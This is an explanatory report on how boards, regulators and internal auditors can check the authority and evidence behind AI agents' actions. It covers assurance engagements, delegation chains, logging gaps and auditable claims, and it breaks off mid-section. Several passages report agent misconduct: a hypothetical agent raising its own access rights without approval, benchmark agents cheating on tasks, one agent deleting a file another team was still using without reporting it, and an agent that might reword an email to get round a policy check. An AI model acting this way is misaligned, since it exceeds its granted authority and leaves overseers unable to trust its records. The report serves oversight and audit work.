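# Auditing the actions of AI agents: how boards, regulators and internal auditors can check authority and evidence

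## AI agents, and who has to answer for what they do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through tools, such as sending an email or making a payment. Companies already sell agents for routine office work. *Autonomous Finance*, a product page from the business-software company SAP, describes an agent that reads payment requests in documents and emails and triggers the payments. The finance-software firm Ramp offers agents that match each invoice with supplier records, contracts, purchase orders and past approvals. Its co-founder Karim Atiyeh says they are "nearing 100% automation in certain cases", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*. These are sellers' descriptions, but they give a fair idea of the work that organisations now hand over to agents.

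When an AI agent moves money in an organisation's name, somebody may later have to judge whether a particular payment was proper. That job often falls to a board of directors, a regulator or an internal audit function that did not run the agent or watch it act. These oversight bodies usually receive a general assurance, which is a statement about the system as a whole, such as a certificate, a test score or a policy. Because a general assurance does not cover individual actions, it can be true without establishing whether the agent had authority to make a given payment.

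### How an agent acts

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot make a payment on its own. The harness is the code around the model that assembles its input, reads its output, calls outside tools, returns their results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

The harness also holds the permissions. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), these determine which actions run automatically, which need someone's approval and which the agent may not take. A separate control, the sandbox, limits what the agent's code can reach. Either control can fail while the other works. For example, a sandbox that confines an agent to the bank's payment service will not stop it from making a payment that is too large.

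In an invented example, a company allows its accounts-payable agent to pay supplier invoices of up to £50,000 each. A member of the finance team asks the agent to pay an invoice for £48,000.

1. The harness sends the model the request, the invoice and a list of the tools available.
2. The model's reply calls for the supplier's bank details. The harness looks them up in the supplier file and sends them back.
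3. The model's next reply calls for the payment tool, with the supplier's name, the account number and the amount.
4. The harness compares this call with its permissions. Since £48,000 is below the limit, it passes the instruction to the bank.
5. The bank moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the model writes that the invoice has gone through.

An action is a step that has an effect outside the model, together with its details. Here the action is the payment, including the recipient, the account and the amount. The closing message is only text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, draws this distinction for people who test agents. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the invoice, the bank's ledger shows whether the payment was made.

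Another reason to look there is that the code that made the payment usually also wrote the log of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both carrying out the steps and logging every one of them among the harness's jobs.

### Two questions about one payment

An overseer who examines the £48,000 payment has to find out whether the agent had valid authority to make it and whether the information the agent used was current at the time.

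A payment can pass the limit check in step 4 and still be unauthorised. Authority depends on a grant, a recorded permission that states who may do what, within which limits and until when. The company may have withdrawn the agent's grant the day before, or limited it to other suppliers. Or the manager who set the £50,000 limit may have had the power to approve only £20,000.

The second question concerns the supporting evidence, meaning the facts, data and checks that the action relied on. Suppose the supplier changed banks that morning, after the agent had read the old account number, or a colleague had already paid the invoice by hand. The agent would still have authority to pay, but it would pay the wrong account or pay the invoice twice. An agent can also have every fact right after its grant of authority has expired. Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other, and the records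 for each usually sit in different systems.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published a hypothetical case in which an AI agent assigned to improve a system's performance raises its own access rights for half an hour. Auditors later find no ticket or human approval, only a log entry showing that the permission was raised temporarily "to complete task". The entry records a purpose for the change but doesn't identify anyone with the authority to allow it.

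### The bodies that oversee, and their reach

The law tends to hold the organisation responsible for its AI agents' actions. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) advise in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, an Australian law firm's guide, that organisations in Australia will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without an explicit human instruction. Singapore's government took a similar position when it launched guidance on agents in January 2026, under which humans are ultimately accountable, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

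The usual model for dividing duties within an organisation is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. In the 2020 version, the first line is the managers who run operations, here the finance team and whoever operates the agent. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and information security, who monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit. The board oversees all three, and external assurance providers stand outside them. A new text, dated 8 July 2026 in the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), replaced that version and addresses boards first. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure remains.

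| Body | What it does | What it can see of the payment | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Answers to stakeholders for oversight; sets the appetite for risk; delegates to management | Mostly reports from management, internal audit and others | Reports from management; work by internal audit, whose plan it approves and whose head it can hire and fire |
| Management's control functions (second line) | Monitor, advise and challenge the teams that run the agent | Whatever monitoring management has set up, sometimes live | Only what management lets them require |
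| Internal audit (third line) | Gives the board and management independent assurance and advice | Any people, resources and data inside the organisation that its work needs | Access within the organisation, with the board's backing |
| External auditor | Gives an opinion on the financial statements | Records that bear on the accounts, often by sample | In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 gives a right to the company's books and to explanations from its staff |
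| Regulator | Enforces the law that applies to the organisation | What the organisation must report and what the regulator requests | Whatever its statute allows, which varies by sector and country |

Internal audit is the best placed of the three lines to examine a single payment, because it has wide access and is independent of the people who run the agent. The second line may know the agent better, but the IIA's 2020 text describes it as "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. Internal audit can lose its independence too. Under the same text, it should not give assurance on activities for which it is, or recently was, responsible, so an audit head who helped set the agent's payment limits should have a qualified outsider check them.

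Internal auditors also have no general right to demand logs held outside their organisation, and a vendor that hosts an agent may hold its log. Evans and colleagues therefore say a board should ask about audit rights in vendor contracts before it approves agents at scale.

The external auditor's job is to obtain enough evidence on whether the financial statements contain a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to the people who use them. In a big company's accounts, a bad payment of £48,000 is unlikely to be material by itself, so the auditor could properly give a clean opinion without having looked at the invoice.

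### What an assurance engagement consists of

A board or regulator that wants more than management's word can ask for assurance. The accounting profession has an established framework for this, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets standards for outside auditors. A practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" to express a conclusion about some subject matter, measured against criteria, so that people other than the responsible party can have more confidence in the result. The framework has five elements: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, evidence and a written report. The IAASB wrote it for outside practitioners, but the same elements work well enough for internal auditors.

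For the invoice, the responsible party is the management that operates the agent, the practitioner is the auditor and the intended user is the board. The responsible party and the intended user can belong to the same organisation. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, explains that they count as separate parties when management runs the operations and the board is ultimately responsible for the organisation.

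The subject matter is what the auditor examines. The parties can define it broadly, as the company's controls over all agent payments, or narrowly, as this one payment. The choice matters because a favourable conclusion on the controls gives only general assurance, and the £48,000 payment could still be an exception.

Criteria are the standards that the auditor applies. Two auditors would apply "the agent held an unexpired grant that covered this supplier and this amount" in the same way, but not "the agent behaved responsibly". According to ICAEW, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

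The evidence for this payment would include the grant, the supplier file as it stood at the time and the bank's own entry. Under the IAASB framework, a practitioner should accept an engagement only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If a company's agent keeps poor records, practitioners may therefore be unable to properly accept the work.

A practitioner's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A board that receives the wording "nothing came to our attention" should recognise it as limited assurance. The IAASB does not allow a practitioner to switch from reasonable to limited assurance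 because there is too little evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion.

### Preventing, monitoring and auditing

An organisation can also stop an agent's act before it takes effect, as when the harness blocks a payment of £52,000, or monitor the agent live so that staff can step in while there is still time. Auditing comes afterwards and works from evidence. A sceptic might reasonably ask whether an organisation that is good at prevention and live monitoring has much need for auditing.

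Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that it does. Blocking stops actions that a rule forbids, but the £48,000 payment breaks no rule that the harness checks. It goes through, and if the supplier complains a week later, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. With live monitoring, a dashboard may show each prompt and tool name but not who approved what, and an auditor cannot recover the approvals from it afterwards.

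Their example is an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both steps, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, triggered a policy check, changed the content and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from one used to get around the policy.

Prevention can nonetheless make auditing easier, since code that intercepts an action can also record it. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, their own firewall, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run and keeps signed records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had chosen, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A delay that short seems a weak excuse for keeping no evidence. But the records were much better at identifying the component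 that made each call than the chain of people and agents that had delegated the task to it, which auditors need to check authority.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable. Nian and colleagues give each its own meaning.

The goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

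A company can pay for extensive auditing and get little accountability if its agent never recorded the approvals. It can also have an agent that keeps the necessary records but is never audited. A board can commission an audit after a complaint arrives, but the records it needs will exist only if somebody designed the system to keep them before the agent paid anyone.

Nian and colleagues set five conditions for auditability. An auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They argue informally that all five are necessary, but do not prove that the list is complete.

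Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. On Evans and colleagues' account of legal liability, by contrast, a company may have to answer for a payment that nobody can reconstruct. There is less evidence on how often real systems fall short. The researchers, again using their own tool, report 617 security findings across six open-source agent projects, but these are flaws in code, which they treat as a proxy for poor auditability. They have not yet audited a deployed agent from start to finish.

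## From a general assurance to a claim that can be checked

A board may receive several kinds of general assurance about its accounts-payable agent. An auditor judging the £48,000 payment needs to know what each one covers before deciding what other evidence to request.

### What the usual documents establish

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, the organisation has an outside certification body assess its management system, including who is responsible for AI, how staff assess risks and how they correct problems. A valid certificate is evidence that these arrangements, within a stated scope, met the standard when the assessors examined them. It is not evidence that the agent's grant was still in force when it paid the supplier. The assessors may have read the procedure for withdrawing grants and looked at a few withdrawals,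 but would not normally have checked every one.

A SOC 2 report usually contains more detail. It gives an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. If the vendor that hosts the payment agent has a clean Type 2 report for the right period, the board has some reason to think that outsiders could not easily tamper with the agent. But accountants test many controls on samples, and the opinion often assumes that customers run certain controls themselves. Setting and withdrawing the agent's payment limits may well be the customer's job, in which case an accurate report on the vendor might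 not cover the control that failed.

Banks also validate their models by having someone who did not build them check whether the data, assumptions and outputs suit the intended use. For an agent that reads invoices, validation might show that it extracts the right amount from nearly all test invoices, but not whether it did so for a particular invoice or who authorised the payment. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms thought traditional validation was unsustainable in its current form as agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members of this forum of regulators and industry note that the models inside one system can change independently. A validation report may therefore describe a combination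 of models that is no longer in use.

A written policy gives the auditor a standard to apply, but no evidence that any person or agent followed it. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA, in separate work that month, found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation.

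Vendor statements matter most where the organisation cannot inspect the system itself. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that this is often the case. Its survey drew responses from 196 firms, but most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 that completed it in full. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, but only 24% did so for third-party systems.

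These figures describe only the firms that took part and don't show that anyone's reliance on a vendor was misplaced. Some of the contracts may include audit rights, and the survey suggests that many firms still have time to negotiate these rights. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact steps such as initiating payments, even counting planned deployments.

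### What a cheating rate can and cannot show

Tests before deployment produce a score, which can look more objective than a policy or a vendor's word. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it publishes such scores for 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

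*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each model attempting each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, cheating in 62.8% of runs. The estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

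Suppose the company's agent runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and makes 1,000 payments a month. If the test rate carried over exactly, the agent would cheat on about eight of them. An auditor could not tell from the score whether the £48,000 payment was one of those eight.

In any case, the rate might not carry over to the company's agent, which has its own harness, tools and permissions, and many invoices may give it no opportunity to cheat. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so a small rate "still adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

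Cheating is also different from impropriety. An agent might cheat by skipping the check for duplicate invoices, even though the invoice it pays is valid. An agent that never cheated could still make an improper payment if it acted under an expired grant.

Test scores can mislead, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks, as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. The paper is by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, which found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Gray Swan avoids this problem by measuring the cheating directly. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

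### What general assurance does better

General assurance is still useful because a board has to decide whether to deploy an agent before there are any actions to audit. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is a good reason to prefer one model to another.

Some risks don't appear in the record of any single action. Suppose twenty banks run their payment agents on one supplier's model, and an update makes all of them slower to notice one kind of fraud. An auditor at each bank might find that every payment had a valid grant. Only someone who knew how many banks depended on that model would see the larger danger. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern about this kind of dependence. Members noted that vendors often change their products at short notice, that firms have limited control over these changes, and that failures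 could be correlated across firms. These were members' views rather than the Bank's policy, but a regulator could hardly investigate such risks to financial stability one payment at a time.

General assurance can also strengthen the audit of a single action. An auditor who relies on a grant log needs some reason to believe that the system that wrote it works properly and that few people can alter it. A recent SOC 2 report on that system is evidence that the log is reliable, and the log supports the finding about the payment.

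The FCA said in October that agentic systems require continuous, conditional assurance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator seems to want closer general assurance of agents after deployment, which would help when certificates and validations go out of date. But that assurance would still be about a system, and an overseer handling a complaint about one payment needs assurance about that payment.

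### The four elements and the three verdicts

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) offers a method for checking narrower claims. It starts from Nian and colleagues' framework for checking whether one action complied with a stated policy, and extends it to claims about many actions. It also adopts the preconditions of an assurance engagement, which are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence.

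A claim is auditable when the parties have specified four things:

1. the policy, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
4. the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from what evidence.

The version matters because an organisation may change its policy between the action and the audit. The names of the writers matter because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The parties have to agree on the decision rule before anyone reads the records, because otherwise an operator who finds an awkward email can argue about what counts as approval.

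The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition because it includes no policy, period, records or rule. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors to state their claims in auditable form and identify the writer of each record. Buyers should also ask whether they or their auditors can obtain those records. For the surveyed firms that depend on vendor assurance, this would be a fairly easy first step.

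Many claims have the form "every action of this kind met this policy". For these, Zhao sets three possible verdicts.

The required records contradict the claim when they establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.

The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records include every action it covers, and if each of those actions conforms to the policy.

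In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the record that is missing.

Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One bad email contradicts it, but a thousand good ones do not support it if another email might have gone unrecorded. Zhao proves results about when support is impossible, and these results depend on having records that the agent and its operators do not control.

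A claim about a single known action avoids part of this difficulty. The company might claim that its agent's £48,000 payment to this supplier was within an unexpired grant of authority under a stated version of its payments policy. The auditor would need the grant record and the bank's ledger, but would not have to show that the ledger included every other payment that month.

Other kinds of claim need other decision rules. To check a claim that an evaluation shows a tool can spot agents with excessive permissions, Zhao would have the auditor identify the version tested, rerun the test and compare the result for each data source with a trivial baseline. CatchBench, Zhao's own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, shows why this comparison matters. One combination of rules has an overall F1 score of 0.654, while flagging every configuration scores 0.601. F1 runs from 0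 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. On two of the six sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything, which a buyer could not tell from the overall score alone.

### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao gives the example of a firm with a document agent that may read one folder of files, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This statement specifies no policy, period or records, and does not define approval. Zhao rewrites it as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

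| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that specifies its recipient and the hash of its attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
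| Records and writers | The agent's own log, which the operator supplies; the grant log, which the authorization server writes and the identity team exports; the delivery log, which the mail gateway writes and the IT department exports |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above. The gateway's log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out. The authorization server's log should contain a grant for each. |

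The authorization server issues grants and keeps the record of them. The mail gateway is the system that every external email must pass through. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It excludes emails without attachments, so an agent could reveal a secret in the body of a message and the claim would still be true. It also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. An operator could narrow a claim until it was true but unimportant, so a board should compare the two versions.

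Zhao then considers five states of the evidence, lettered A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lists the tools the agent may use, includes an approval step and allows the agent to send email to any domain. That email permission is broader than the agent's task requires, since the task involves only one outside lawyer or firm. But the configuration does not record what the agent sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true. A board that relies on a demonstration of the approval screen is in much the same position.

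State B adds the three logs for email tx-19. On 4 March, at 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that user Alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for a particular recipient and attachment hash. The agent's log entry, at 10:02:14, refers to the same grant. One second later, the gateway recorded delivery to that recipient and computed a matching hash from the attachment itself. The grant was valid at the time. Records from three separate systems therefore show that this email met P-7. The claim about all of March remains unsupported until the auditor matches every other delivery to a grant.

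The email in State C, tx-23, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log records a confirmation made in its chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, again with a matching hash. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim.

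This verdict depends on the authorization server's log being complete. Alvarez may still have intended to send the email, and the verdict does not establish who is legally responsible. The policy required a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface is weaker evidence of authority than a grant.

In State D, the agent's log for email tx-31 again contains no reference to a grant. It also lacks the correlation identifier, a shared reference that lets an auditor match entries about one email across different logs. But the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage, and that log may have recorded a valid grant. The verdict on tx-31 is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

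In State E, the agent's log carries a valid signature, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and all the checks pass. But the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains only three. The signature helps to show that nobody altered the entries the operator supplied, but it can't reveal an email that was never logged.

The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the records don't show who sent this one. The authorization server has no grant for it, so it contradicts the claim if the agent sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log did not capture, or the log may have dropped the entry, but a person may also have used the same account. The verdict stays open until another record shows who sent the email, such as an identifier at the gateway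 for the program that connected.

The email tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim, whatever happened to tx-31 and the fourth email. Without tx-23, those two would make it impossible to tell whether the claim was true. In either case, the operator learns that it needs to put the correlation identifier on every email and have the gateway record which program sent it and check for a grant before delivery.

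Zhao constructed this case for teaching, ran no agent and has not tested the method. A test would start with complete records that contain known violations. The testers would delete fields or whole logs, and also shorten a log and sign it again. They would then time each check and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, wrongly reported a contradiction or failed to recognise that a claim was undecidable. Until someone does this, it is hard to know how well auditors would manage with the much larger and messier logs of a real company.

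The method also leaves out materiality and sampling, which professional auditors use to keep their work manageable. Under Zhao's rule, one unapproved email in 100,000 contradicts the claim just as 50,000 would, but a board may reasonably want to know how many there were. The definition requires a decision rule but does not prescribe one, so the parties could agree in advance to tolerate a stated number of exceptions, as long as the claim no longer contained the word "every".

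### How one missing field can block a verdict

In State D, the evidence was missing by accident, but a company can also design its log so that certain questions can never be answered. Nian and colleagues prove a simple result about this for structural policies, which are rules a machine can check from recorded fields. One example is "This tool requires prior approval from the user."

If a field that a policy requires is missing from every step in the log that could supply it, including approval steps, the policy is undecidable from that log. This is written π(L) = ⊥, where π is the policy and L is the log.

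Suppose a policy allows the payment agent to pay only suppliers on an approved list. The agent's log records the time, amount and confirmation number of 10,000 payments, but not who was paid. The log would be identical whether every payment went to an approved supplier or one went to someone else, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent followed the policy. More entries of the same kind would not help. The auditor needs a record that names the payees, such as the bank's ledger.

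Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result". The result also holds only if the field is necessary. If a policy requires a manager's approval only for payments above £50,000, an auditor can clear a payment of £48,000 from a log with no approval field.

An organisation can find such gaps before anything goes wrong by listing the fields needed to check each of its policies and comparing the list with what its logs contain. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of policies for which an auditor could tell from the record whether the policy was followed. A company that can check only half of its policies this way may do better to add a few fields than to store its existing logs for longer.

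A log that meets a published minimum may not give an auditor enough evidence. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on identity and authorization for AI agents from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that an agent asked to send an email, but an auditor would need more to check P-7, which depends on the recipient and the attachment.

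Undecidable verdicts could reward bad record-keeping, because an operator who loses records gets a milder-sounding result than the finding of violation that complete records might have supported. Zhao proposes that auditors report the missing record as a finding in its own right. An organisation can go further and make the record part of the policy. If a rule requires every payment to have a grant reference in the log, a payment without one violates that rule, whether or not somebody approved it.

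### Rules that depend on meaning

P-7 suits this method because an auditor can check it largely by comparing records. The auditor checks whether two recipients are the same, whether two hashes match and whether the approval came before the email. Two auditors with the same records should therefore reach the same verdict.

Zhao acknowledges that other rules can't be checked this way, such as one that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A log may show which file the agent sent, to whom and when, without showing whether the file identified anyone. The hash shows that the file is unchanged but not what it contains, so somebody has to read it. Even then, the answer may depend on facts outside the document. A report that mentions "the only dentist in the village" contains no name, but a recipient who lives nearby would know who it was.

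An organisation could keep a copy of every attachment and have a person or another AI model judge each one. This would produce evidence, perhaps good evidence, but two reviewers might disagree about the dentist. The parties could reduce the disagreement by agreeing on a list of details that count as identifying. But as the list becomes more exact, the rule becomes one about names, dates and addresses, and may have less to do with the harm it was meant to prevent. Keeping the copies would also create a new store of private information.

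An auditor can instead check a structural rule. Nian and colleagues give the example of a policy that an agent may not make an external network call after accessing a certain class of data without sanitisation, which means removing or masking sensitive details. With the right fields in the log, an auditor can establish that the sanitisation step ran before the agent sent the file. But the step could run every time, as the policy requires, and still miss the mention of the dentist.

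## When an agent's action is validly authorised

In Zhao's example, policy P-7 stated exactly what counted as a grant. Companies seldom have a single policy that does this. The payment limits may be in a board paper, the agent's permissions in a settings file and the payment request in a chat window, and the three may conflict. To judge authority across all of them, an auditor needs a definition of valid authorisation whose parts can be tested one by one.

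The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the company. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants that links an action back to the principal. An agent's action is validly authorised when five conditions hold:

1. The principal held the power to take the action.
2. A grant passed that power to the agent.
3. The grant covers this action, including its details.
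4. The grant was in force, and nobody had revoked it, at the moment of the action.
5. No link in the delegation chain passed on more than it held.

If the records contradict any of these conditions, the action was unauthorised, even if the others are met. If the records contradict none of them but don't show whether every one is met, the verdict is undecidable.

### The five conditions and the £48,000 payment

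A company can normally pay its own suppliers, but auditors still need to check the first condition for these payments. If the invoice is in a sister company's name, or the bank account holds clients' money, the company may have no right to spend that money on the invoice, and authorising the agent to pay it cannot create that right.

For the second condition, the auditor needs evidence that somebody decided to let the agent pay invoices. The £50,000 setting in the harness is not enough, because the developer who entered it may have had no payment authority to delegate.

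The amount is the easiest detail to check under the third condition. The grant also has to cover the supplier, the account and the kind of payment, since permission to pay invoices does not extend to deposits or loans. It has to state what the limit applies to as well. If the agent had already paid this supplier £30,000 that morning, the £48,000 payment would be within a limit of £50,000 per invoice but over a limit of £50,000 per supplier per day.

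The company's policy should state in advance the moment at which an agent must hold a grant for a payment to be authorised. Suppose the harness sends the instruction at 16:58, the manager withdraws the grant at 17:00 and the bank accepts the instruction at 17:03. A sensible choice is the point after which the company can no longer stop the payment, and the auditor then has to check that the different systems' clocks agree. If the agent had no grant at that moment, a manager's approval the next day does not make the payment validly authorised. The law sometimes lets a principal adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which can settle who is bound by it, but the agent still had no grant when it acted.

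The fifth condition requires the auditor to compare each grant of authority with the one above it. Suppose the board lets the finance director approve payments of up to £250,000, the director lets the accounts-payable manager approve up to £20,000, and the manager gives the agent a limit of £50,000. Each document looks valid by itself, but the manager has given the agent a limit £30,000 above her own. The agent's £48,000 payment is therefore unauthorised, although an £18,000 payment through the same chain would have been authorised. The auditor must also use the limits that applied on the day of the payment, because the manager's limit may have risen since then with a promotion.

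Delegation chains can also branch. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research published in November, describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as a graph. When someone withdraws one grant, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authority remains valid. This lets other people's work continue, but it also means that the agent's continued access is weak evidence that a particular payment was authorised. Suppose the purchasing and facilities departments share a payment agent, and facilities withdraws its grant on Monday. On Tuesday, the agent may properly pay an invoice for purchasing, but not one for facilities.

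The same survey describes SAGA, a system that separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. A company with a purchasing agent and a payment agent needs the same distinction, because the purchasing agent may be allowed to message the payment agent but not to order a payment.

### Access, company authority and legal authority

"Authorised" can mean three things. Technical access means the software lets the agent do something. Organisational authority comes from the company's own rules, usually a schedule that limits the authority delegated from the board. Legal authority concerns whether the agent's act binds the company to outsiders.

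Human staff often keep their passwords for a while after changing jobs, which leaves them with access but no organisational authority. In ISACA's hypothetical case, the agent that raised its own permissions gained access, but nobody had given it authority. An agent can also have authority without access, for example when a manager properly grants it a higher limit but nobody has updated the harness.

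Lawyers distinguish actual from apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about customer-service chatbots, traces a chatbot's actual authority to the protocols and scripts that the business gives it. Apparent authority depends on what the business has led customers to believe, and the business's conduct must make it reasonable for a customer to rely on what the chatbot does.

Suppose the company's agent also places orders, and the company has told a supplier to deal directly with the agent. The agent has a limit of £50,000, which the supplier does not know about, and it orders £60,000 of goods. The company may well have to pay. An internal auditor would still be right to report that the agent exceeded its organisational authority, even if the lawyers conclude that the contract is binding.

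Agency law does not fit software well. Under the usual American statement of the law, an agency relationship needs the consent of both agent and principal. *The rise of the machines*, a note by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, adds that common-law agency presumes the agent is a legal person. An AI agent cannot owe duties, make contracts in its own name or be sued. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to get around this by asking whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised the conduct.

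Scholars disagree about how far agency law can be applied to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) defends its usefulness because it deals with third parties, which computer-science theory about software agents has neglected, but warns against treating AI systems as if they were people. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts whether the conventional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are also principals and that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with them, though she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

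Lee's point matters in practice to auditors because the developer of the model behind the payment agent does not appear in the company's delegation chain, yet an update from that developer could change which invoices the agent pays.

Despite these objections, a company can still decide what its own software may do. Organisational authority needs only a rule and somebody with the power to make it, so an auditor can check whether an agent had it without waiting for the courts. The legal question matters when an outsider has relied on the agent, and the auditor should then refer it to a lawyer.

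### From an identifier to a token

The records that could show whether these conditions are met come largely from systems that control access. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing internet standards could work together for agents. The six engineers come from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on the identity of software adopted the draft and has replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, whose minimum audit fields Zhao examined. The new version is also a draft, so its requirements may change after a vendor promises to comply with it.

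Suppose Osei, a member of the finance team, wants the agent to pay invoices for her.

The agent first needs an identifier, a string that is unique within the company's systems and does not change while that identity exists. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft from Anthropic, proposes that platforms never reassign identifiers. If a platform reused them, an auditor could trace a log entry from March to an agent created in June.

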